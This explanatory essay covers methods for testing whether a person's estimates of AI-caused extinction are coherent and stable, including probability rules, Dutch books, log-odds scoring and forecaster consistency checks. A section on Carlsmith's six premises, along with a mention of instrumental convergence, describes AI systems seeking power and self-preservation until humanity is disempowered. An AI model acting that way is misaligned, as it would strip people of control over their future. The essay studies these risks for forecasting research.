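# Checking whether a person's AI catastrophe estimates are coherent and stable

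## What coherence and stability mean for one person's estimates

Many AI researchers and executives have estimated the chance that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity or do comparable harm. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), which Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, posted an estimate on X of the chance that AI will kill all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*).

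Waiting for the outcome is a poor way to check that number. If the event happens, nobody will be alive to check it. If people are still alive in September 2036, their survival will be only weak evidence for low estimates over high ones. A person who said 10% gave survival a 90% chance and a person who said 0.1% gave it 99.9%, so survival favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.11. There is also no past record to check the number against. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to Hubinger's figure because nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no established field has a track record of predicting one.

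These problems concern accuracy, meaning how close a probability comes to what actually happens. Two other properties, coherence and stability, can be tested now. A person's probabilities are coherent if they agree with one another under the rules of probability. They are stable if they tend to stay the same unless the person has learned or reconsidered something. Hubinger's figure alone is not enough to test either property, because both tests compare answers. A tester would need to ask Hubinger several related questions together to check coherence, then ask them again some weeks later to check stability.

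### Probability as degree of belief

Estimates of AI extinction are usually read as subjective probabilities, or a particular person's degrees of belief, because there are no frequencies to base them on. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but no such count exists for planets that have built advanced AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls this general difficulty the problem of the single case. For example, a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias.

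Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of this view, analyzed degrees of belief in terms of bets. In his account, a person believes in an event to degree 0.10 if 10 cents is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. This test is awkward for extinction, because no winner could collect. The usual fix is to ask what price the person considers fair to both sides, whether or not anyone places the bet.

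De Finetti also assumed that each person has one exact price, but many people don't. Hubinger gave a lower bound, and others give a range. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A lower bound or a range still constrains a person's answers to other questions, though less than an exact figure would.

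### Events inside other events

Two probabilities can be compared only if it is clear which events they refer to. Human extinction is the narrowest of the three events considered here. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. If AI systems held power permanently but kept people alive, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. An AI catastrophe is broader still and covers any very large loss of life or of human control caused by AI. An AI-designed pandemic that killed a billion people, but from which societies later recovered, would count only as an AI catastrophe.

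Dates and causes nest in the same way. Extinction by 2036 would also count as extinction by 2100, and extinction caused by AI would also count as extinction from any cause.

Writers define these terms differently, and the definitions can determine whether two estimates contradict each other. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "catastrophic" for harm that reaches about 10% of the world's population but still allows recovery, and "existential" for harm from which humanity could never recover its full potential. No event is both under those definitions, so a person could coherently give 5% to a catastrophic outcome and 10% to an existential one. Those estimates would be incoherent under the wider definition of catastrophe, which includes existential outcomes. "X-risk" also varies in meaning. Grey and Segerie use it for existential risk in general, while the mathematician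 Timothy Gowers uses it only for extinction by AI in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society.

### The four rules

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, list ten conditions that related forecasts should satisfy. Four rules do most of the work for estimates of AI risk:

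1. **An event cannot be likelier than an event that contains it.** A person who gives 10% to extinction by AI must give at least 10% to existential catastrophe from AI.
2. **An event and its negation sum to 1.** With 10% on extinction by AI before 2036, 90% is left for no such extinction.
3. **Exclusive causes add up to the total.** If the only routes to extinction by AI are loss of control at 6%, deliberate misuse at 3% and everything else at 1%, the total is 10%.
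4. **P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).** With 40% on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2036, and 25% on extinction by then given superintelligence, the chance of both is 10%.

The second rule is easiest to see in ordinary forecasting. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri and colleagues (2023) ask for the probability that over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and separately for the probability that half or fewer will be, so the two answers must sum to one.

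The third rule needs the most care because real causes overlap. Grey and Segerie expect most real-world AI risks to combine several causes. In their example, misuse corrupts a system's training and gives it the wrong goals. If a person counts that scenario under both misuse and loss of control, the parts will add up to more than the total, and the mistake is in how the causes were listed. For two overlapping causes, the correct total is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

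The danger with the fourth rule is losing track of the condition. "Extinction given superintelligence" and "extinction" are different quantities, and in the example above one is two and a half times the other. News reports can blur them. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Maxwell (2026) attached the words "without proper safeguards" to Hubinger's estimate, which on a natural reading makes it a conditional probability.

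Together, the rules mean that even a lower bound on one estimate limits others. Anyone who gives more than 10% to extinction by AI within a decade must also give more than 10% to extinction by AI before 2100, and less than 90% to a decade without it. If the same person puts 40% on superintelligence within the decade and thinks extinction by AI would be practically impossible without it, their probability of extinction given superintelligence must be above 25%. They may never have considered that figure and may be uncomfortable with it.

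A well-known argument for obeying these rules is based on bets. Suppose someone believes that misuse and loss of control are the only two routes to extinction by AI, and that they can't both happen. This person prices a $1 ticket on the first at 5 cents, a $1 ticket on the second at 8 cents, and a $1 ticket on extinction by either route at 10 cents. A bettor can buy the combined ticket from the person for 10 cents and sell the person the two separate tickets for 13. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the bettor keeps 3 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person's prices are "coherent" in the technical sense if no Dutch book can be made against them, which is true exactly when the prices obey the rules of probability.

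The argument has critics, partly because people can have reasons to bet differently from what they believe. But the sure loss is perhaps best seen as a symptom of inconsistent pricing. The person in the example prices the same thing at 10 cents or 13 cents, depending on how somebody frames the offer. Frank Ramsey, who worked out much of the theory in the 1920s, thought this dependence on framing was the absurd part.

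### Log-odds

Percentages are a misleading scale for small probabilities. An increase of one percentage point doubles a 1% risk but raises a 50% risk by only a fiftieth. Log-odds correct for this. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Log-odds added by one more percentage point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
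| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.04 |

The log-odds scale suits studying how opinions change because evidence multiplies odds. If a person learns something that is twice as likely to turn up in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not, their odds of catastrophe should double, whatever they were before, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds. In percentages, the same evidence takes one person from 1% to about 2%, another from 10% to 18% and a third from 50% to 67%. These changes are equal in log-odds, but someone who looked only at the percentage points would conclude that the third person had overreacted or that the first had ignored the evidence.

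The effect is just as strong at the top of the scale. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy appears with a p(doom) of 99% in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 99.9% in Grey and Segerie's list, and 99.99% in Scribner's article. The three figures lie within one percentage point of each other, but the odds range from 99 to 1 up to 9,999 to 1, a hundredfold difference. It is impossible to tell from the figures alone whether Yampolskiy's view changed or only the rounding did. An estimate of exactly 0% or 100% cannot be placed on the log-odds scale because its log-odds are infinite. Evidence multiplies the odds, so no amount of it could move them from zero.

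### Disagreement, contradiction and change

The rules of probability apply to one person's beliefs, so two experts can both follow them perfectly even if one puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.01%. Their disagreement is not incoherence in the technical sense, although people sometimes call it incoherent. Philosophers differ on whether such a gap must involve a mistake. Some hold that a given body of evidence supports only one rational probability, so two people with the same evidence should agree. Others allow people to start from different probabilities.

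In practice, experts seldom share the same background. Field surveyed 111 AI professionals, about a tenth of those invited, and found that their beliefs clustered around two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such concepts. This correlation cannot show whether reading about the concepts makes people worry or worried people are more likely to read about them. It also describes differences between people, so it doesn't show whether any of the 111 held contradictory beliefs.

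Taking medians across people can produce a contradiction that no individual holds. Suppose three people consider two mutually exclusive routes to extinction by AI. The first gives 10% to misuse and 0% to loss of control, the second does the reverse, and the third gives 0% to both. Their totals are 10%, 10% and 0%. The median for each route is 0% but the median total is 10%, so the group medians don't add up, although each person's estimates do. Testing coherence therefore requires each person's own set of answers.

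A person contradicts themselves if they hold two beliefs at the same time that no reading of the questions can reconcile. An example is giving a 10% chance to extinction by AI before 2036 but a 5% chance to extinction by AI before 2100. Many apparent contradictions can be reconciled. Hubinger called the risk from existing models low in the same statement that gave the figure above 10%, but the larger figure concerns systems that do not exist yet.

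A person's estimates can change over time without being incoherent. Someone who gave 10% to extinction in January and 8% to existential catastrophe in June has broken no rule if their estimate of extinction had fallen to 6% by June, so a tester has to ask linked questions close together. Gowers describes a change that came with reasons. Until recently, Gowers worried more about climate change than about AI. After agreeing to join the scientific advisory panel of a new AI safety institute, Gowers decided to think harder about extinction risk, read up on the arguments, and came to regard some of the objections made in a January 2025 conversation as ones that better-informed people had long since answered. Gowers now takes the risk more seriously, but the post does not try to settle on a probability, so readers can't tell how large the change was. The size of the change is also unclear for Paul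 Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano "now" sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. "Now" suggests that Christiano's view changed, but "meaningful" is too vague to show by how much.

A person's estimate may change because they updated on new evidence or arguments, or only because of the moment at which they were asked, which is called occasion noise. The two kinds of change look the same if only the estimates are recorded.

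### Coherent, stable and possibly wrong

The rules constrain how a person's probabilities relate to one another but leave their general level almost free. One person might put the chances of extinction, existential catastrophe and AI catastrophe before 2100 at 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.1%, while another puts them at 50%, 60% and 80%. Both sets satisfy the first rule, but they cannot both be close to right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this standard permissive because it allows states of mind "that we would normally call crazy", and gives the example of a person who is certain that a particular sentence rules the universe. A person can also satisfy the first and third rules without thinking, by answering 0% to every question about disaster.

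Incoherence is more informative, because it guarantees that the estimates could be more accurate. The philosopher James Joyce proved that, for any set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth however the world turns out. Suppose a person gives 15% to extinction and 95% to no extinction, and we measure distance by the sum of squared errors. If humanity survives, the total error is 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.025, while answers of 10% and 90% would have scored 0.020. If humanity dies out, the totals are 1.625 and 1.620, so the coherent pair is again closer. The improvement is small, and the proof does not show that every coherent pair is closer to the truth. A person who switched to 90% and 10% would be coherent but, if humanity survives, much less accurate than before.

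Some evidence on how closely coherence and accuracy go together comes from language models rather than people. Paleka and colleagues asked eight models logically related questions about events that had resolved by August 2024, then compared each forecaster's consistency with its accuracy. The more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities, but other checks were only weakly related to accuracy. The researchers then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to related questions until they agreed. It became more consistent on the checks it was optimized for but not on the others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. A plausible reading is that good forecasters are consistent because they understand the subject, and that adjusting the numbers afterwards does not improve that understanding. The experiments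 covered events only months away, so they cannot show whether the pattern holds for people estimating a risk decades away.

Stability, too, may not mean what one would like it to mean. Grey and Segerie's list of September 2025 puts the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, at 10–20%. Scribner reports the same range from Hinton in August 2026, after a year in which, by Axios' account, AI made great leaps in autonomy and in its ability to speed up AI research. Hinton may have expected those leaps, good and bad news may have cancelled out, or he may simply be repeating the answer he remembers giving. He told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", which fits the last explanation but doesn't rule out the others. The published range would be the same in all three cases. Asking the person a question they have no ready answer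 for, such as the chance that humanity gets through the next thirty years without losing control of AI, and asking for the reasons behind the answer, might help tell these explanations apart.

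## Writing a set of linked questions and scoring contradictions

A coherence test needs questions whose answers constrain each other. They also need careful wording, because loose wording can make a coherent person look confused.

### Building the questionnaire

The tester first fixes one event, one date and any conditions. "Will AI destroy us?" leaves all three open. "Will there be no living humans at the end of 2100?" is much better, since it clearly excludes a collapse of civilization that leaves survivors. Paleka and colleagues gave every forecasting question a title, a resolution date and a body of text defining what would count as a yes. A question about extinction needs the same detail, even though no one could record a yes. Linked questions must also share the same assumptions, such as that no treaty restricts AI development.

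The four rules then supply the other questions. Suppose a respondent puts human extinction by the end of 2100, from any cause, at 4%.

| Linked question | Answers that fit a total of 4% |
| --- | --- |
| Extinction by the end of 2050 | At most 4% |
| Existential catastrophe of any kind by the end of 2100 | At least 4% |
| No extinction by the end of 2100 | 96% |
| Extinction by the end of 2100 started by AI, by a pandemic, by nuclear war, by anything else | Four answers that add up to 4% |
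| Superintelligence by the end of 2100, and extinction by then given superintelligence | Two answers whose product is at most 4% |

The questions about causes need a rule for mixed cases, such as an AI system releasing an engineered virus that kills everyone. Sorting cases by what started the chain of events puts this one under AI alone.

Conditional questions can form longer chains. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) illustrates one with made-up figures. In the example, AI has a 50% chance of scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. The chance that annual world economic growth exceeds 15% by 2045 is 45% if AI passes that mark and 10% if it doesn't. The chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 is 20% if both happen, 8% if only AI passes its mark, 5% if only growth does and 1% if neither does. Multiplying along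 each branch and adding the results gives 7.4%, so a person who gave these answers should also say 7.4% when asked directly for the chance of catastrophe.

A chain like this is useful only if the conditions affect the later estimates. Karger and colleagues contrast it with a chain whose first question is whether the Red Sox win the World Series, which should not change any later estimate. Paleka and colleagues had a language model score pairs of questions for relevance, to avoid combinations such as the value of SpaceX given a rise in Sri Lankan rice production.

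The order of the questions also matters. If the question about total extinction comes straight after the four causes, a careful respondent will add up the four answers, and the test will measure only arithmetic. It is better to put unrelated questions between the linked ones and shuffle the order for each respondent. In *Accounting for Individual Differences in Decision-Making Competence*, participants first judged how likely various events were within the next month, then later in the session judged the same events over the next two years.

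Separating linked questions works less well on people than on language models. Paleka and colleagues could send a model each question in a separate query, but a person may remember an answer from ten minutes ago and make the next one match. Agreement may therefore reflect memory rather than coherent estimates, so it is less informative than a contradiction, which the respondent had a chance to notice and correct.

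### One person or two groups

The same person has to answer all the linked questions. Suppose a tester instead splits a large sample at random and asks half about the four causes and half about total extinction. The causes add up to 7% on average in the first half, and the average total is 4% in the second. The difference shows that the way of asking affected the answers, but the tester can't conclude that anyone contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both versions, and people who had seen both might have noticed the mismatch and fixed it. The same limit applies to the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, which gave some versions of its extinction question to only part of the sample.

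Budescu and Du (2007), in *Coherence and Consistency of Investors’ Probability Judgments*, used the within-person design. They asked each person for both direct probabilities and quantile estimates, which are values that a quantity has a stated chance of staying below. They could then compare the two sets of answers.

### A sure loss

Ruth, an invented respondent, estimates the chance of human extinction by the end of 2100 from each possible first cause: AI 3%, pandemic 2%, nuclear war 1%, anything else 1%. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, she puts the total chance of extinction by that date at 4%. Every extinction has exactly one first cause, so her four estimates should add up to her total, but they add up to 7%.

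If Ruth's answers are treated as prices for tickets that pay $100, a bettor can sell her the four cause tickets for $3, $2, $1 and $1, and buy a ticket on total extinction from her for $4. She has then paid $7 and received $4. If AI or one of the other causes starts an extinction, her ticket on that cause earns her $100, but she owes $100 on the ticket she sold. If humanity survives, no ticket pays anything. Ruth loses $3 in every case. This avoids the usual problem with bets on extinction, because she hands over the $3 at the start and nobody has to survive to collect it.

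This is a Dutch book, and de Finetti proved that one can be made against a person exactly when their prices break the rules of probability. The result doesn't identify which of Ruth's answers is wrong. She could make them consistent by raising her total to 7%, cutting her causes to a combined 4%, or settling somewhere in between.

The sure loss may not prove that Ruth is irrational. Critics have pointed out that she can refuse to bet. She might also be happy to buy any one ticket at her price without wanting all four, which is sensible if the stakes are large. Perfect coherence is also more than any human can manage, because the rules require certainty about every logical truth. A mathematician who is unsure of a true theorem already breaks them.

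These are good reasons not to call Ruth irrational, but a tester needs only the discrepancy between her 4% and her 7%.

### Measuring the contradiction

The simplest score is the number of violations, which for Ruth is one. Counts are easy to compare between people who answered the same questions, but a near miss counts as much as a wild mismatch. The gap in percentage points measures size, and it equals the dollars she lost to the bettor. The trouble is that equal gaps can hide very different errors:

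| Sum of causes | Stated total | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 57% | 3 | 1.05 | 0.12 |
| 7% (Ruth) | 4% | 3 | 1.75 | 0.59 |
| 3.1% | 0.1% | 3 | 31 | 3.46 |
| 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.06 | 7 | 1.95 |

The people in the top three rows would each lose $3 to the bettor. One of them is barely inconsistent, while another gives extinction a probability 31 times higher when asked about causes than when asked about the total. The person in the bottom row has a gap of only 0.06 points, but one of their answers is seven times the other. The ratio shows this difference but fails near 100%, where 99% and 99.9% differ by a ratio of only 1.01. The gap in log-odds works at both ends of the scale.

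A scoring rule borrowed from research on everyday risks can miss contradictions between small probabilities. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, asked people about opposite events, such as having a car accident and staying accident-free, and counted a contradiction only if the two answers added up to 90% or less, or to 110% or more. By that rule, a person who gives extinction a 1% chance and survival a 92% chance is consistent, although the second answer implies an 8% chance of extinction.

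Paleka and colleagues score contradictions by the largest profit that a trader could guarantee, but they change the terms of trade. Their imagined market maker adjusts prices on a logarithmic schedule, so if the event happens, the trader earns as much for having moved its price from 1% to 2% as from 40% to 80%. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

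−2 ln(√(p(1−q)) + √((1−p)q)).

Answers of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points but score almost six times as much. Answers of 1% and 92%, which passed the ten-point rule, score 0.035 and fail.

Ruth would still pass. If her causes imply a 93% chance of survival, comparing that with her 4% for extinction gives a score of only 0.004. She wouldn't fail until her causes added up to nearly 9%, more than twice her stated total. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold with a presidential election in mind, where both parties have a real chance, so a tester interested in extinction would need a stricter one.

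A single formula can also score a whole questionnaire. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (2024) bases such scores on loss functions, which measure how far a person's answers are from coherent ones. No score should let errors in opposite directions cancel. *Improving Correspondence Through Coherence* criticizes an earlier coherence score for averaging signed errors. Under that score, Ruth could overshoot her total by three points on one set of causes, undershoot it by three on another, and still be rated perfectly coherent.

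### False alarms

Rounding is the most obvious innocent explanation. If Ruth rounded every answer to the nearest whole percent, her real figures for the causes could add up to anything from 5% to 9%, while her real total could be between 3.5% and 4.5%. These ranges don't overlap, so ordinary rounding can't explain the contradiction. But if the form accepted only whole numbers and she was unwilling to enter zero, her real figures might be 2.5%, 1.5%, 0.1% and 0.1%, which add up to 4.2% and fit her total. This error grows as a questionnaire lists more causes, because ten tiny risks entered as 1% each add up to 10%. A form that accepts decimals or odds such as 1 in 5,000 avoids the problem, and Karger and colleagues also recommend training people on probabilities below 1% before asking for them.

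The tester should treat "less than 1%" as a range. Suppose a respondent gives that answer for each of the four causes and 2% for the total. Coding each "less than 1%" as 1% produces a sum of 4% and a false contradiction, when the real sum could be anything between 0% and 4%. The tester should check whether any figures within the stated ranges satisfy the rules. If Ruth had answered "less than 1%" for nuclear war and for other causes, AI and pandemics alone would still have come to 5%, so her contradiction would remain.

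Differences in interpretation are harder to detect from the numbers. Perhaps Ruth missed the instruction about first causes and imagined that AI would engineer the pandemic and start the nuclear war. She would then have counted those 2% and 1% chances twice, and her real total would be 3% for AI plus 1% for everything else, which matches the 4% she gave. Everyday questions can also be read in different ways. Sinayev and Peters describe a person who gives an 80% chance of driving accident-free for five years and a 40% chance of getting into an accident. They score this as inconsistent, but it could be coherent if the person's second answer included accidents as a passenger.

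A short follow-up can settle many of these cases. After the questionnaire, the tester shows Ruth her two figures and asks how she understood the questions. If she says she forgot about pandemics when she gave the total, the contradiction was real. The tester should keep her original answers, since any changes she makes now are a response to being shown the contradiction.

### Tests from forecasting research

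Psychologists already use tests of this kind, mostly with everyday events. One belongs to a set of decision-making tests that Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff published in 2007. In *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016) gave it to 250 psychology students, who judged how likely ten events were over the next year and over the next five years. Students could earn ten points for rating events no more likely over one year than over five, and six for rating a specific event, such as dying in a terrorist attack, no more likely than a broader one that includes it, such as dying of any cause. The other four points were for opposite events, whose probabilities had to add up to exactly 100%, so a student who answered 33% and 66% lost the point. The average score was 15.3 out of 20, so on average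 students broke a rule almost five times.

Sinayev and Peters counted each kind of mistake separately among 1,413 American adults. The average participant contradicted themselves on 1.27 of 4 pairs of opposite events, 0.40 of 4 nested pairs and 1.83 of 8 pairs that differed only in the time period. People who made one kind of mistake were only slightly more likely to make another, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23. Even mistakes of the same kind were barely correlated across pairs. So a single contradiction like Ruth's is weak evidence about how coherent she is in general. It may also come from trouble with numbers rather than from her view of the risks, since people with weaker numerical skills made more mistakes with opposite and nested events.

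The Coherence Forecasting Scale is a more specialized test. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed it in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* to measure how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. Ho and Budescu (2020) describe five parts, covering questions with two outcomes, questions with three, time horizons, distances in space and probability intervals. When people retook the scale a week later, their two scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.76, which is far from perfect but high enough to suggest a lasting difference between people. In *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation*, Ho also generated parallel sets of questions automatically, so a tester can examine the same person twice without repeating the questions.

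High scorers on the scale were better forecasters in all three tournaments that Ho and colleagues studied, and the scale predicted accuracy better than any other personal measure they collected. But it may not be the quickest way to find good forecasters. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used a battery of tests that included this scale and the 2007 tests and took about 103 minutes. Scores on the whole battery correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.70 among 170 participants. A 17-minute selection that included neither coherence test still correlated at 0.61.

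A person can do well on a general test and still give AI estimates that don't fit together. "Coherence" sometimes means something even less related to those estimates. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) found that superforecasters, people selected for excellent records on short-range questions, matched or beat other groups on coherence. The tasks were puzzles with a correct answer, such as working out the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram from figures in the question. Solving them doesn't show that a superforecaster's separate estimates of extinction by AI, pandemic and war add up to their total. The method in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* is closer to Ruth's questionnaire because it measures each person's incoherence from several of that person's own related forecasts.

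### Automated checks

Software can produce far more linked questions. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to build related sets from questions that were either taken from prediction sites or generated from news articles. From two questions A and B, for example, it would write "A and B" and "A or B". The four probabilities must satisfy P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B). Another call to a language model rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relation, such as a supposed negation that was not the opposite of the original. This screening helps prevent the false alarms that ambiguous wording also causes with human respondents.

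Paleka and colleagues ran most forecasters on 5,000 sets of linked questions, 500 for each of ten checks. The variety matters because a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several checks, including negation and paraphrase. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of both the negation and the paraphrase checks. It did better where one event implied another, failing 27% of those checks on questions from prediction sites and 18% on questions from news articles. The checks don't require knowing what happened, so the researchers could also build 3,000 of them from questions that will not resolve until 2028.

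FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports that newer models rarely make such plain logical mistakes, so the company looks for forecasts that break no logical rule but make little sense together. Its example is an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, alongside a 7% chance that it invades Austria. Together these imply a seven-in-eight chance that Austria is invaded if any of those countries is. A reviewing model adjusts such forecasts, and the score is the average adjustment per question, in percentage points. Among nine forecasting agents, scores ranged from 0.96 for the most consistent to 2.04 for the least, and the ranking by consistency was close to the ranking by accuracy.

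The same method would be harder to apply to AI risk. A score in percentage points would again understate errors in small probabilities. The reviewer would also have to decide which combinations of estimates are absurd, and experts disagree about that. Someone who gives extinction by AI a 2.5% chance by 2035 and a 3% chance by 2100 implies that five-sixths of the risk through 2100 falls by 2035. One reviewer might call that a mistake, while another might see it as reflecting the view that humanity will either lose control of the first superintelligent systems or learn to manage them for good.

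## Comparing the parts of an estimate with the whole

Any one of Ruth's four causes would be enough for extinction, so her estimates for them are added together. In many arguments about AI, however, the catastrophe happens only if every step goes wrong. A person can estimate the probability of each step going wrong, assuming the earlier ones have, and separately estimate the probability of the conclusion. By the fourth rule, the probabilities of the steps should multiply to the probability of the conclusion.

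### Six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is perhaps the best-known argument of this kind. Joe Carlsmith wrote it while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It splits one route to existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. They concern AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. Good Judgment, a company that runs panels of superforecasters, later collected a panel's probabilities for the same premises, and the table gives the medians from May 2023. Each running product is the chance that a premise and all those before it are true.

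| Premise, by 2070 | 2021 report | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
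| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith reported the product as about 5%, though he has since raised his estimate. He regards the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build these systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. A tester therefore has to ask for the chance that a catastrophe happens and all six premises are true. If the question is only about catastrophe from power-seeking AI, a coherent person should give a higher number than the product.

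Comparing estimates step by step also shows where two people disagree, which comparing their totals can't do. The superforecasters' medians imply a 10% chance of reaching the trillion-dollar disaster, and Carlsmith's figures imply 14%. Nearly all of the difference between their totals comes from the last two steps. The sixth step is partly an ethical question, because the answer depends on how good a future run by AI systems would be. When Good Judgment first asked 21 superforecasters about this step, their answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

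### Three totals from one panel

The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median estimate for all six together was 1%. Good Judgment also asked two shorter questions. The panel gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2070 and, assuming it does, a 6% chance that loss of control of AGI will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Those two multiply to 2.4%.

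Differences in date and definition can account for the gap between 1% and 2.4%. The larger estimate covers another 130 years and doesn't require all six premises to be true, so it should be higher. The panel's 80% for the first premise is also compatible with its 40% for AGI by the same year, though the gap is surprisingly wide. The first premise is only that certain systems will be possible and affordable, while the 40% is the probability that AGI will exist, and the two thresholds also differ.

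The gap between 0.2% and 1% is harder to explain this way, because both figures refer to the same event and the same date. But it could appear even if nobody on the panel contradicted themselves, because multiplying the median for each step doesn't always give the median of people's own products, just as adding medians doesn't always give the median of their totals. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first gives 50% and 2%, the second gives 2% and 50%, and the third gives 2% and 2%. Multiplying each person's two estimates gives 1%, 1% and 0.04%, so the median product is 1%. But the median for each step is 2%, and multiplying those medians gives only 0.04%.

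This can happen in either direction. In September 2022, before the panel's 21 superforecasters could see and question each other's views, their medians for the six premises multiplied to 0.9%, while the median of their direct totals was 0.3%. The product of the medians was therefore three times the median direct total in the first round, but only a fifth of it in the last. Anyone who took these gaps as evidence about how individuals think would have concluded from the first round that people overestimate the steps, and from the last that they underestimate them.

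### What the individual reviewers answered

Of the 21 superforecasters in the first round, 17 gave a single figure for every premise and for the total. For 13 of them, the six premises multiply to the stated total, allowing for rounding. Most of these 13 probably calculated their total by multiplying, so the match is not strong evidence of coherence. One gave a total of 0.000002%, which is close to the 0.00000175% that their premises multiply to and is unlikely to have come from intuition. Good Judgment's questionnaire also asked reviewers whether multiplying their answers gave a different result from estimating the total directly, which invited them to multiply.

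The other four are more interesting:

| Reviewer | Answers to the six premises (%) | Product | Direct total | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 67.5, 72, 70, 7, 5, 6 | 0.007% | 5% | 6.60 |
| B | 90, 80, 95, 40, 15, 10 | 0.4% | 15% | 3.76 |
| C | 60, 95, 50, 50, 20, 98 | 2.8% | 5% | 0.61 |
| D | 85, 95, 100, 100, 20, 99 | 16% | 12% | 0.33 |

Reviewer B gave 10% to the sixth premise but 15% to the total, which is a contradiction because the chance that all six premises are true can't be higher than the answer to any one of them. Reviewer A's direct total is about 700 times the product of A's answers. A's last three answers are 7%, 5% and 6%, all close to the 5% total, so A may have given the overall chance of each event instead of its chance given the earlier steps. If so, A misread the form and holds a fairly ordinary view. A fifth reviewer gave a total of "20% or around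 0%", with steps that multiply to 0.0002%. The 20% matches that reviewer's answer to the sixth premise, which again suggests confusion about whether to assume the earlier steps.

Three of the four people gave a direct total higher than the product of their estimates for the steps. We would expect this if splitting an argument into steps lowers the result, but three people are not much evidence, and one of them may have misread the questions.

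### Does splitting lower the answer?

People who worry about this effect call it the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step something like 50%. The product then depends mostly on the number of steps. Three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% estimate falls between those figures, and Soares suspects that it mainly reflects the report's format.

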